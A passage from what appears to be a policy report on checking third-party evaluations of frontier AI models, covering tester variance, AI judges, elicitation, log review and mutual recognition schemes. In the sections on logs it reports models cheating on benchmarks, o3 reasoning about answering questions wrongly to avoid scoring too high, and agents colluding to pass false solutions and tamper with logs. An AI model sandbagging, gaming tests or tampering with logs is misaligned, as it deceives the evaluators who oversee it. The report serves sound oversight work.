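No report of a fourth exercise appears to have come out by early December 2026. The network has moved towards written guidance instead. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members and outside experts discussed best practices for automated evaluations (NIST, 2026).

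### How much one tester's results vary

The hacking tests of July 2025 are the most useful evidence on repeatability, because the institutes let each model try every task ten times. The tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles from two public benchmarks. On Intercode, the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model was similarly inconsistent on 39 (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). A tester who ran each task only once could have recorded either success or failure on about half of the tasks.

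Overall success rates were steadier than results on single tasks. Their uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts but barely changed over the next five. However, five attempts may be too few to show whether a model can do a particular task at all. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89% chance in ten.

The institutes also changed the settings one at a time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average Intercode score by about 39%. The other model was much less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because its remaining settings already limited the randomness. The sensitive model is Model E in the detailed results but is mistakenly labelled Model F in the report's key findings.

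Rewording the agent's instructions had no clear effect on success, and neither did removing one of its tools. The models found simple ways around a missing tool, such as running Python from the command line, but without the Python tool, one model used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode and the other used 120 times as many. A tester who set a low token limit could have recorded failures where one who set a higher limit recorded successes.

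The token limit itself made little difference in this exercise. Both models had mostly stopped improving before one million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. This doesn't hold for the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested later, which were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Some of the failures were perfectly repeatable but probably mismeasured the models' abilities, because the tests had faults. In one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts. The agent had tried to download a file that opened normally in a web browser, but the test computer couldn't reach it. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The tasks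 could still be solved by other routes, so a stronger model might have succeeded. But any institute that used the same files would have had the same faults in its tests, so its agreement with the others would have been very little evidence that the results were correct.

### How much different testers' results vary

The November 2024 exercise is the cleanest comparison of testers because three institutes gave the same model the same questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in the US institute's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 89.9% in Singapore's.

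The three teams then shared their code and logs and traced the disagreement to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction, which means that more than 60% of the errors Singapore first counted came from the test rather than the model.

The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that checks whether a model makes things up by including some questions with no answer in the text. The UK gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US spent more time refining its instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. No institute had made a mistake, and the gap of more than nine points came solely from the different amounts of work they put into elicitation.

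These figures show why an evaluator's stated margin of error can mislead. If σr is the spread of one tester's repeated results and σL is the spread between testers, the total spread σR is given by:

σR² = σr² + σL²

The UK and US institutes stated margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points for their reading scores. The standard deviation of the three institutes' scores was 4.7 points, more than ten times either margin. For the maths test, it was 3.4 points before the institutes compared their code and 0.9 afterwards. With only three institutes, these standard deviations are rough estimates. Repeating the test would have narrowed the margins but would not have revealed the software differences or the effect of better prompts.

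Agent tests add another cause of disagreement, the scaffold, which is the software that controls the agent and gives it tools. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many public benchmarks, found that changing the scaffold on a software-repair benchmark moved scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the company that hosted the model caused even wider swings. Two evaluators could therefore use the same questions and scoring rules and still get very different results because they used different hosts for the same model.

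### When developers and outsiders report different scores

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outsider concerns o3, a now outdated OpenAI model. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems. Epoch then tested the version that OpenAI released to the public and, on 18 April 2025, published a figure of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

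Both figures could be correct, because OpenAI and Epoch had not tested quite the same thing. OpenAI's December figure came from a version of o3 with more computing power than the public one. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or a different set of problems, since one edition of the benchmark had 180 problems and another had 290.

The figure an official should rely on depends on the decision. The lower figure is a better guide to what an ordinary customer would get. The higher one would be more relevant for a dangerous capability, because a well-funded attacker might also buy more computing power. A company wants its model to look good at maths, so outsiders tend to suspect that its score is too high. But the company would prefer a low score on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon, so the official should suspect that weak elicitation has made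 that score too low.

Epoch also had ties to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's questions, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch still published a result that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence of independence.

Anthropic reported that the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of error of three points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but couldn't identify which ones, because organisations that run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts or temperature. The 16 runs make it unlikely that Epoch's lower score was due to chance, but they don't show which set-up was better.

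Two other well-known comparisons don't show whether different evaluators would get the same result from the same test. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published results from safety tests that each had run on the other's public models. Each company used its own tests, so the exercise showed only what a rival's methods could find. For their July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the US and UK institutes evaluated the model together, so there are no separate results to compare.

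### Disagreement between graders

Hacking tests often have a clear outcome. In other tests, someone has to review what the model wrote or did and decide whether it was dangerous. Evaluators commonly use another AI model, called a judge, for this because people are slow and expensive.

In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Singapore put harmful requests to two models in ten languages, and native speakers at the participating institutes checked an automated judge's verdicts on the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and the judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four languages. They disagreed most commonly over answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The judge often detected the warning and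 accepted the answer.

An overall disagreement rate can hide a very poor grader. Japan's institute published the full counts for 400 answers from each model on one set of requests:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the judge also flagged | 41 | 11 |
| Judge's miss rate | 49% | 63% |
| Disagreement across all 400 answers | 10% | 5% |

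The judge missed a larger share of bad answers on Model 2 than on the other model. Its overall disagreement rate was still lower on Model 2, mainly because there were fewer bad answers to miss, so an official who considers only that rate would wrongly conclude that the judge did better there. The judge raised no false alarms on either model, so it could be trusted when it flagged an answer as bad, but not when it passed one.

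The judge may be less reliable than these figures suggest, because Japan's graders could see its verdicts while they worked. In the July 2025 exercise on fraud and data leaks, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts separate from the graders' main worksheet. Disagreement was higher, averaging about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The change of procedure may have contributed, but the material was also harder to grade because graders had to follow an agent through a series of actions instead of reading one answer. For example, when an agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

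Human graders were also an imperfect standard. In South Korea's part of the multilingual exercise, four reviewers disagreed substantially on some answers, and one occasionally reversed a verdict on a second reading. In the July exercise, graders differed over whether an agent could safely send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. More graders would not settle that question, because the institutes first had to decide what counted as unsafe.

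National law and translation also complicated the tests. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's graders pointed out that the copyright had expired there. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Even so, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the models had given different answers, not because the graders had judged similar answers differently.

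The number of countries involved is also a poor measure of how many independent tests took place. Adan and colleagues point out that Kenya's institute graded Swahili answers from Singapore's platform, using scoring tools that Singapore had built. They find no record that Kenya had direct access to the models. Kenya contributed linguistic expertise that Singapore lacked, but it could not have caught an error in how Singapore ran the models.

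Two 2026 studies measured grader disagreement more closely. Neither tested dangerous capabilities, so their numbers don't apply directly to dangerous-capability testing, but both used judges in a way that evaluators in that area might.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A careful model should then have noticed that information was missing instead of giving a confident answer. Four models answered, and four judges from the same four companies graded all 200 answers. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' κ, was 0.65. The formula is:

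κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For instance, if the judges would agree 60% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.65 would mean they agreed 86% of the time.

The choice of judge still affected the conclusion. Judges tended to favour models from their own company, even after Afrasyab allowed for some judges being more lenient in general. For GPT-5.5, the advantage was about 10 percentage points, and leaving out OpenAI's judge changed which model appeared safest. The judges were also more lenient than at least one of the doctors who graded a sample of 50 answers. Each judge rated between 66% and 84% of these answers as suitably cautious, while one independent clinician accepted 52% and another 70%, so the experts also disagreed about how cautious an answer needed to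 be.

The other study, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), ran 2,160 episodes in which AI agents handled airline or retail customers. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same episode twice. But it agreed in only 56.2% of episodes with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks whether the customer database ended up in the correct state.

Im's most worrying result concerns 11 episodes in which people confirmed that an agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's rules. The judge passed at least 10 of them, apparently because the conversations ended politely. A judge that used a stronger model still passed six. When Im gave the stronger judge the company's rules, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly. A simple program also caught all 11 by checking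 only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. The program was told which tasks called for a change, but evaluators usually design their own tasks, so they could supply the same information. With only 11 episodes, the exact miss rates are uncertain.

Among tests for dangerous capabilities, grader disagreement probably matters least in hacking tests, where a program can confirm a break-in. It matters more when experts assess written advice about a pathogen, or when a judge reads thousands of an agent's actions to decide whether it tried to escape supervision. An evaluator that reports only how consistently its judge grades such material omits the more important figure, how often the judge misses what a careful expert would flag.

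### Which differences would change a decision

Many of these differences would not change an official's decision. After the institutes corrected their maths scores, the UK and US results still differed by 1.6 points, which would matter only if the model scored almost exactly at the threshold. To judge whether a difference could change the decision, the official needs to compare the score's distance from the threshold with the spread between testers.

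Suppose an authority acts when a model breaks into more than 50% of a set of targets, and an evaluator reports 44% with a standard error of two points. The threshold seems comfortably far away, at three standard errors. If different testers' scores also vary by 4.7 points, as they did on the reading test, the total spread is:

√(2² + 4.7²) ≈ 5.1 points

The threshold is then only about 1.2 standard deviations away, and a second competent team could easily report a figure above it. The true spread might be larger or smaller for a hacking test than for a reading test. An official who doesn't know that spread should at least not treat the evaluator's own margin of error as the whole uncertainty.

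Averaging the testers' scores would usually be a mistake. If the three reading scores had measured a dangerous ability, their average would have been 77.8, but the US result showed that the model could reach 82.7. The two lower scores would reflect less effective elicitation, and an attacker could copy the better method. The official should use the highest score, after checking that the tester did not give the model an unfair advantage or count wrong answers as right.

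Grading can also move a result across a threshold. In Japan's figures for Model 1, people found 20% of the answers unacceptable, while the judge found 10%. An authority with a 15% limit would reject the model if it used the people's grades but accept it if it used the judge's. For Model 2, the figures were 7.5% and under 3%, so the authority would accept it either way, even though the judge's miss rate was higher than for Model 1.

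Comparisons between models need particular care. For example, the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model depends partly on comparing benchmark scores. If the old and new models were tested with different scaffolds, the change of software could hide an increase of ten points or more. The developer should therefore rerun both models with the same set-up. Some errors would then affect both scores about equally, although a scaffold that suits the old model better could still hide part of the increase.

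## Checking a particular result before accepting it

Even a competent, independent evaluator can produce a bad result. It may have tested the wrong version of a model, left a broken tool on the test computer or drawn a conclusion that the scores don't support. An authority should therefore check the particular result before relying on it. It can start by confirming that the evaluator tested the right model, because otherwise the rest of the report hardly matters. It can then examine the elicitation, the choice of test items and the logs, and finally check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

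### The available guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers, and is written for evaluators who use existing tests. It excludes tests of AI agents, tests of a model's safeguards, human uplift studies, expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results.

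These are large omissions for anyone concerned with dangerous capabilities. Zero Energy, for example, is a test of an AI agent, and an uplift study is the most direct way to learn whether a model helps novices with biology. The network notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, so an authority can treat those practices as a minimum.

The US has a similar document, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released as a draft in January 2026. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. A separate NIST draft on uplift studies is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

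*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is also useful for chemical and biological tests. It sets out 28 criteria for what a developer's report should disclose about benchmark tests, such as the number of questions and how graders worked. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. The score covers only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test could get full marks. Officials will find the standard most useful as a list of what to ask for.

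The official will usually have to ask for the information needed to check a result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results, mostly from ordinary benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was rarely a second score to compare it with.

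### Whether the evaluator tested the right model

A model can change a good deal between an outside test and its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can happen even within the 20 business days that the EU Code considers appropriate for most tests. The authority can therefore ask the developer to confirm that customers will get the version named in the report, or to list what has changed.

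Even the right version of a model may perform poorly if the company hosting it has set it up badly, so the report should name that company. Some hosts store the weights with less precision to save memory, and others format prompts wrongly. The network advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large gap. But it suggests doing this on an exploratory set, which may contain only two to five items. A set that small can reveal that a model is producing gibberish, but is far too small to detect a ten-point drop in its score.

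An authority could ask for the score on a complete public benchmark instead. A test of ordinary ability, such as mathematics, is best because the developer has no reason to want a low score on it.

### Whether the elicitation was adequate

The authority should ask about the set-ups that the evaluator tried and dropped, as well as the one behind the final score. The network wants evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. A record showing 20 versions of a prompt, the last ten of which made no difference, would be better evidence of serious effort than a statement that the evaluator elicited the model thoroughly.

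The record may also show that the evaluator had a different goal, such as ranking several models fairly. For that purpose, it might give every model the same prompt, even if the prompt suits some of them badly. A low score from that test is weak evidence about what a model could do with a prompt written for it.

How hard an evaluator can try also depends on what the developer allows. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs), which combine access to the model, information about it and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

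| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a failure to find the capability would show |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, basic information, at least 20 business days | Prompts and tools did not bring the capability out |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind the model's answers, details of the developer's test methods | Further training did not bring it out either |
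| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal workings, the developer's full test reports and transcripts, more than 20 business days | A search inside the model also found no sign of it |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 provides only basic assurance, which might be enough for a minor update. They suggest AL2 for a large jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

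The difference between AL1 and AL2 matters most if a model might be hiding an ability. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise, training on a single correct example was enough to restore a hidden ability, but an evaluator with AL1 access can't train the model. AL3 was still largely untried in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

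Outside evaluators have often had less than AL1. The UK institute and Apollo Research had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. A developer may also give deep access to the model but little time to use it, so the authority should ask about access and time separately. It should also check what the evaluator did with its access, because a result from an evaluator that could have trained the model but didn't is in effect an AL1 result.

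### Whether the evaluator kept its final test items apart

If an evaluator adjusts its prompts until a model does well on a set of questions, the prompts are partly fitted to those questions, and the model may do worse on new ones. The network considers using the same questions to adjust the prompts and to report the score one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

To avoid overfitting, the network recommends dividing the items into three groups. The evaluator experiments freely on two to five items, tunes its prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the total, and doesn't look at the remaining 20 to 30% until the tuning is over. The reported score comes only from this last group. An authority can ask which items were in each group and when the evaluator first ran the last group.

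Keeping only part of a small test for the final score makes the result much less precise. If a model solves 12 of 100 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks is plausibly between 7% and 20%. If the evaluator keeps only 25 tasks for the final score and the model solves three, the range is about 4% to 30%. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with so few tasks might do better to write more tasks.

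Scoring a model on the same items used for tuning usually makes the score too high, which is a reason to doubt an "above threshold" report but not a "below threshold" one. A tuned score may be realistic for some threats, since a criminal would also keep adjusting prompts to break into a particular network.

### What the logs show

A complete log contains the model's instructions, each step it took and the grader's decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of faults that only the logs revealed. Some faults make a model look more capable than it is and others less capable, so the faults an official should look for depend on the result.

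| What the logs show | Usual effect on the score | Report it casts doubt on |
|---|---|---|
| The model looked up the answer or tricked the grader | Too high | "Above threshold" |
| The model refused, or gave up without explanation | Too low | "Below threshold" |
| A tool was missing or kept failing | Too low | "Below threshold" |
| The grader rejected correct answers | Too low | "Below threshold" |
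| The model recognised the test and held back | Too low | "Below threshold" |

CAISI searched its old logs for cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has built it. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models had found answers on the internet. On CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit a particular software flaw, some had crashed the target server instead. NIST reports that models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs.

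Reading a few logs may not be enough to find cheating at these rates. A random sample of 60 logs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case if cheating occurs in 4.8% of logs, but only about a one-in-six chance if it occurs in 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of finding a case at the lower rate, an official would have to read about 1,000 logs.

CAISI has AI models read every log for signs of cheating. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several models each receive the log, the intended solution and a list of known tricks. Each model rates its confidence that cheating took place from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more counts as a detection. These reviewers can also make mistakes, so the network recommends checking such tools against people's judgements on a representative sample. An authority could ask to see that comparison.

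Strict rules against cheating can make a test understate what a model can do. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench used to forbid models to look up more information about the flaw. CAISI now lets them download and study the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but they still can't look up a ready-made attack. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also explains that its cyber tests now let models install software and visit a list of approved websites. Limiting models to approved sites makes cheating harder, but the result may understate what an attacker could do with the whole internet.

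An official with limited time to check a "below threshold" report should read the failed runs first. In some of the tests that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failures. They also cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, that understated the ability of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In their own study of an airline customer-service test, mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often agents could succeed five times in a row.

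Signs that the model recognised the test are harder to interpret. In one log that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would count against it. Such a passage is a good reason to reject a low score. But the network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a log with no such passage is only weak reassurance, and none if the evaluator couldn't see the model's reasoning.

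The logs themselves may be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to get false solutions past the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. An authority should therefore ask whether the model could reach the scoring software or the logs during the test, and whether the evaluator kept a copy of the logs somewhere the model couldn't reach. Investigators may struggle to reconstruct events afterwards. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues note that the July incident produced so much material that the outside investigators had to leave substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

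### Whether the conclusion follows

A score means little until someone decides what it implies about the danger. McCaslin and colleagues want each report to state which scores would be strong evidence that a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator chose those scores before running the test. An evaluator that chooses them afterwards can set the threshold for danger just above the model's score.

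Their worked example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. Answering these questions is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, because the model may just be good at multiple-choice questions. This reasoning depends on the earlier checks, since a model could also score below 60% by refusing to answer.

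An official should also look for changes to the test. OpenAI's report on o3 included a version of ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, that had open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a threshold or human score from the original version would no longer apply.

STREAM also asks what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, whether there was notable disagreement about the results, and how long the developer allowed for interpreting them before release. If a test finished on Thursday and the model came out on Monday, the developer had very little time to investigate a strange result.

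### Two small tests the authority can run

An authority can learn a lot from a small amount of its own testing. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model succeeded at 12 of 100 hacking tasks. The authority runs 25 fresh tasks of the same kind, and the model succeeds at 8. The success rates are 12% and 32%, and the rate for all 125 tasks together is 16%. If the true rate were the same for both sets, the standard error of the difference would be:

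√(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/100 + 1/25)) ≈ 0.082

The gap of 0.20 is about 2.4 standard errors. If the two sets differed only by chance, eight or more of the 20 successes would fall among the fresh tasks about 2% of the time. The authority should investigate before accepting the result.

The fresh tasks may have been easier, the authority may have elicited the model better, or the evaluator's runs may have had a fault. The authority can narrow this down by running some of the original 100 tasks with its own set-up. If the model now succeeds at about 30% of them, the evaluator's elicitation or equipment probably caused the gap. If it still succeeds at about 12%, the fresh tasks were probably easier. A leak of the original answers would not explain the gap, because it would normally make the model do better on the original tasks.

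Ruling out easier tasks from the start would be simpler. The evaluator could write 125 tasks and let the authority set aside 25 at random before testing begins. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends keeping some test data private so that evaluators can detect leaks. An authority could use the same private data for this check.

A close match would be much less informative than a large gap. If the model's true success rate on the fresh tasks were 30%, it would succeed at eight or more of the 25 only about half the time. Five successes would give a gap of about one standard error, which could easily occur by chance. An authority that needs to detect smaller differences has to run more tasks.

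The authority can also check the grading. Suppose it draws 60 transcripts at random from the thousands that the evaluator produced, has experts grade them without seeing the original verdicts, and finds no errors. The formula for reference models applies here too:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The authority can therefore be 95% confident that the grading error rate is below about 5%. But if every error were a success recorded as a failure, the true success rate could be almost 17% when the reported rate is 12%. If the threshold were 15%, the true rate could exceed it even though the reported rate does not.

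The 5% limit also applies only to the verdicts as a whole. If 12% of the transcripts record successes, a sample of 60 will contain about seven of them. Even if none of those seven contains an error, the error rate among recorded successes could still be as high as 35%. An authority should therefore sample mostly from the successes if it doubts an alarming result, and mostly from the failures if it doubts a reassuring one.

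Experts who re-grade transcripts can find only errors that appear in the transcripts. If a broken tool stopped the model early, they would correctly grade the run as a failure. The fresh tasks are more likely to reveal such a problem, provided the authority uses its own equipment.

### Checking hazardous material without circulating it

Some test items, such as working cyber-attacks or detailed questions about pathogens, are too dangerous to share for checking. Publishing them would also spoil the test for later models.

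ISED recommends deciding what to disclose based on the audience. The public might get a description of how the evaluator made and validated the questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples. Government institutes and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer might need details of particular weaknesses to fix them.

A redacted question can still be informative. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, black marks hide the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but the reader can see what kind of protocol the question asked for, roughly how long the hidden passages were, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. STREAM also lets developers leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the report.

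An authority that wants to inspect the test items itself can send cleared staff to the evaluator's premises. Two specialists could draw 40 questions at random from a set of 300 on virology, work out their own answers before opening the answer key, and take away only a count of the key's errors. If they found no errors, the authority could be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the key's answers were wrong. The specialists should draw the questions themselves, because the evaluator might choose its best ones.

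Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use document rooms, escorts and staff screening for this kind of visit. For remote reviews, they suggest accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file the reviewer opens. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where the evaluator could run its questions on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. However, enclaves still required everyone involved to be online at the same time, and such tools were not yet efficient enough for reliable large-scale use.

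These arrangements all reduce the number of people who can find a mistake. Anyone can report a wrong answer in a public set of maths problems, but two specialists in a locked room may share the same misconception and can't ask a colleague. If they leave with only a count, nobody at the authority can go back to the questions when a new concern arises about a new model. The authority also can't run the questions on another version of the model without the evaluator's help.

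An authority that accepts an institute's statement instead of sending its own specialists is relying on one more organisation. It should at least ask who reviewed the material, how many items they saw and who chose those items. If the result is close to a threshold, the authority should probably send its own staff.

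## Accepting foreign results under mutual recognition agreements

Checking foreign results one at a time is slow, so governments that exchange many of them often sign a mutual recognition agreement, which is usually the strongest form of reliance. The governments agree in advance which results count and who is qualified to produce them, and each then accepts any result that meets those conditions.

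### What a country can recognise

A country can recognise another country's test data, inspections or certificates. If it recognises test data on bicycle helmets, it accepts a foreign laboratory's measurement of the shock to the dummy head, then draws its own conclusion. If it recognises inspections, it accepts a foreign inspector's report on the helmet factory. If it recognises certificates, it accepts a foreign body's statement that the helmet meets a standard, which makes sense only if the standard is good enough for both countries.

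A country can also recognise a named foreign laboratory or certifier, which may then assess helmets against the importing country's rules. An American laboratory could approve helmets for sale in the EU this way, even if the American rules were completely different.

A country that accepts another's test results does not have to copy its rules or decisions. Two countries could accept the same study of a pesticide's toxicity, and one could ban the pesticide because more of its people drink from shallow wells. All countries keep the right to set their own levels of environmental protection, as the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* points out. The EU AI Office could likewise accept a British finding that a model broke into a test network in seven of ten attempts, and still disagree with the British government about whether that was tolerable.

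### Chemicals: accepting the test data

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981. Seven other countries, including India and Brazil, have joined it. The system is based on a Decision of the OECD's governing council, and OECD Decisions legally bind all members except those that abstained when the council adopted them.

Suppose a laboratory in India tests a new pesticide that a company wants to sell in Germany. For each study, the laboratory follows an OECD test guideline, which sets out the method, and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. These principles, introduced after a laboratory fraud scandal, cover equipment, storage, record-keeping and other matters. India's monitoring authority inspects the laboratory, and most such authorities carry out inspections every two or three years. Inspectors from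 other countries evaluate the national monitoring programmes, normally every ten years.

The German regulator can review the study without visiting India. According to the OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019), it can look up the laboratory in yearly overviews of inspections on a password-protected website. It then checks whether the scientist in charge of the study declared full compliance. A vaguer statement, such as that the laboratory worked "in the spirit of" good practice, is a reason for doubt. If everything is in order, Germany has to accept the data. If not, it can ask for an inspection of the laboratory or an audit of the study. The OECD's *Recommendations for Requesting and Carrying Out Inspections and Study Audits* (2000) gives advice on such requests.

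For a non-member such as India, the duty to accept data covers only studies completed on or after the date the country formally confirmed that it would follow the system's rules. It doesn't cover a study if part of the work took place in a country outside the system, even if a member's inspectors had visited the site. A second act in 1989 narrowed the original 1981 Decision by restricting the duty to data from countries that had set up monitoring authorities, as the Government of Canada explains.

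The OECD puts the net savings from its chemicals programme at about €309.5 million a year. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows how it got this figure from data for 2016 to 2018. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings. Companies introduced about 11 new pesticides a year, spent €21.5 million on testing each one, and sold them in an average of 3.5 world regions. The OECD assumed that without the system, each additional region would have rejected 35% of the test data, and companies would have had to repeat those tests:

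11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35% comes from surveys of companies, which benefit from the system, although the OECD considers it conservative. If the true figure were 20%, the savings on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. Common paperwork and shared software account for less than €10 million of the total savings. The programme costs about €8 million a year, so the savings would be well above the cost even if the OECD's estimate were several times too high.

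AI institutes don't yet have an equivalent of the OECD's test guidelines for chemicals. The OECD began its work on chemicals in 1971 by looking at individual substances such as mercury. It took until the mid-1970s to decide that countries needed common testing tools, and until 1981 to make accepting foreign results compulsory.

### Medicines: accepting the inspection

Under a mutual recognition agreement, the EU and the US recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. Before the agreement, both might inspect the same factory in Ireland within months of each other, although each had far more factories to inspect in countries with weaker oversight.

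Each side had to assess the other's inspectors before relying on them. The Europeans had a single agency to assess, the FDA, and finished in June 2017. The FDA had to assess the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU. It reviewed their laws, procedures and inspection reports, and watched European inspectorates audit one another.

Recognition started on 1 November 2017 with the eight countries that the FDA had approved by then. The FDA added the others as it finished assessing them, ending with Slovakia in July 2019, so a slow assessment in one country didn't delay recognition of the rest.

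Each side now normally accepts the other's inspection reports on factories in the other's territory, but can still inspect a factory itself if it has a particular reason. The agreement at first excluded some products, including vaccines, where a manufacturing mistake can be especially hard to detect. The FDA still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine, whoever inspected the factory.

### IT security: accepting the certificate, up to a ceiling

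The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The product's maker hires a laboratory to evaluate it, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. About 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's certificates.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it has more security features. Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014, they have recognised them only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation followed detailed requirements that the members wrote together for that type of product, in which case the limit can be as high as EAL4. A product can have an EAL5 certificate, but other members only have to treat it as EAL2.

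This ceiling is sensible because deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement. Two laboratories can easily follow the same checklist, but they may disagree about how hard to attack a chip. A smaller group of European countries long recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices, because their laboratories shared a method for attacking them.

Members can also refuse to recognise a certificate if a product will protect classified information. Before a new country's certificates count, experts from existing members watch its certification body at work on real products. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and its members have agreed not to try to enforce it in court. They follow it because each wants the others to keep accepting its own certificates.

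### Medical devices: one audit for five regulators

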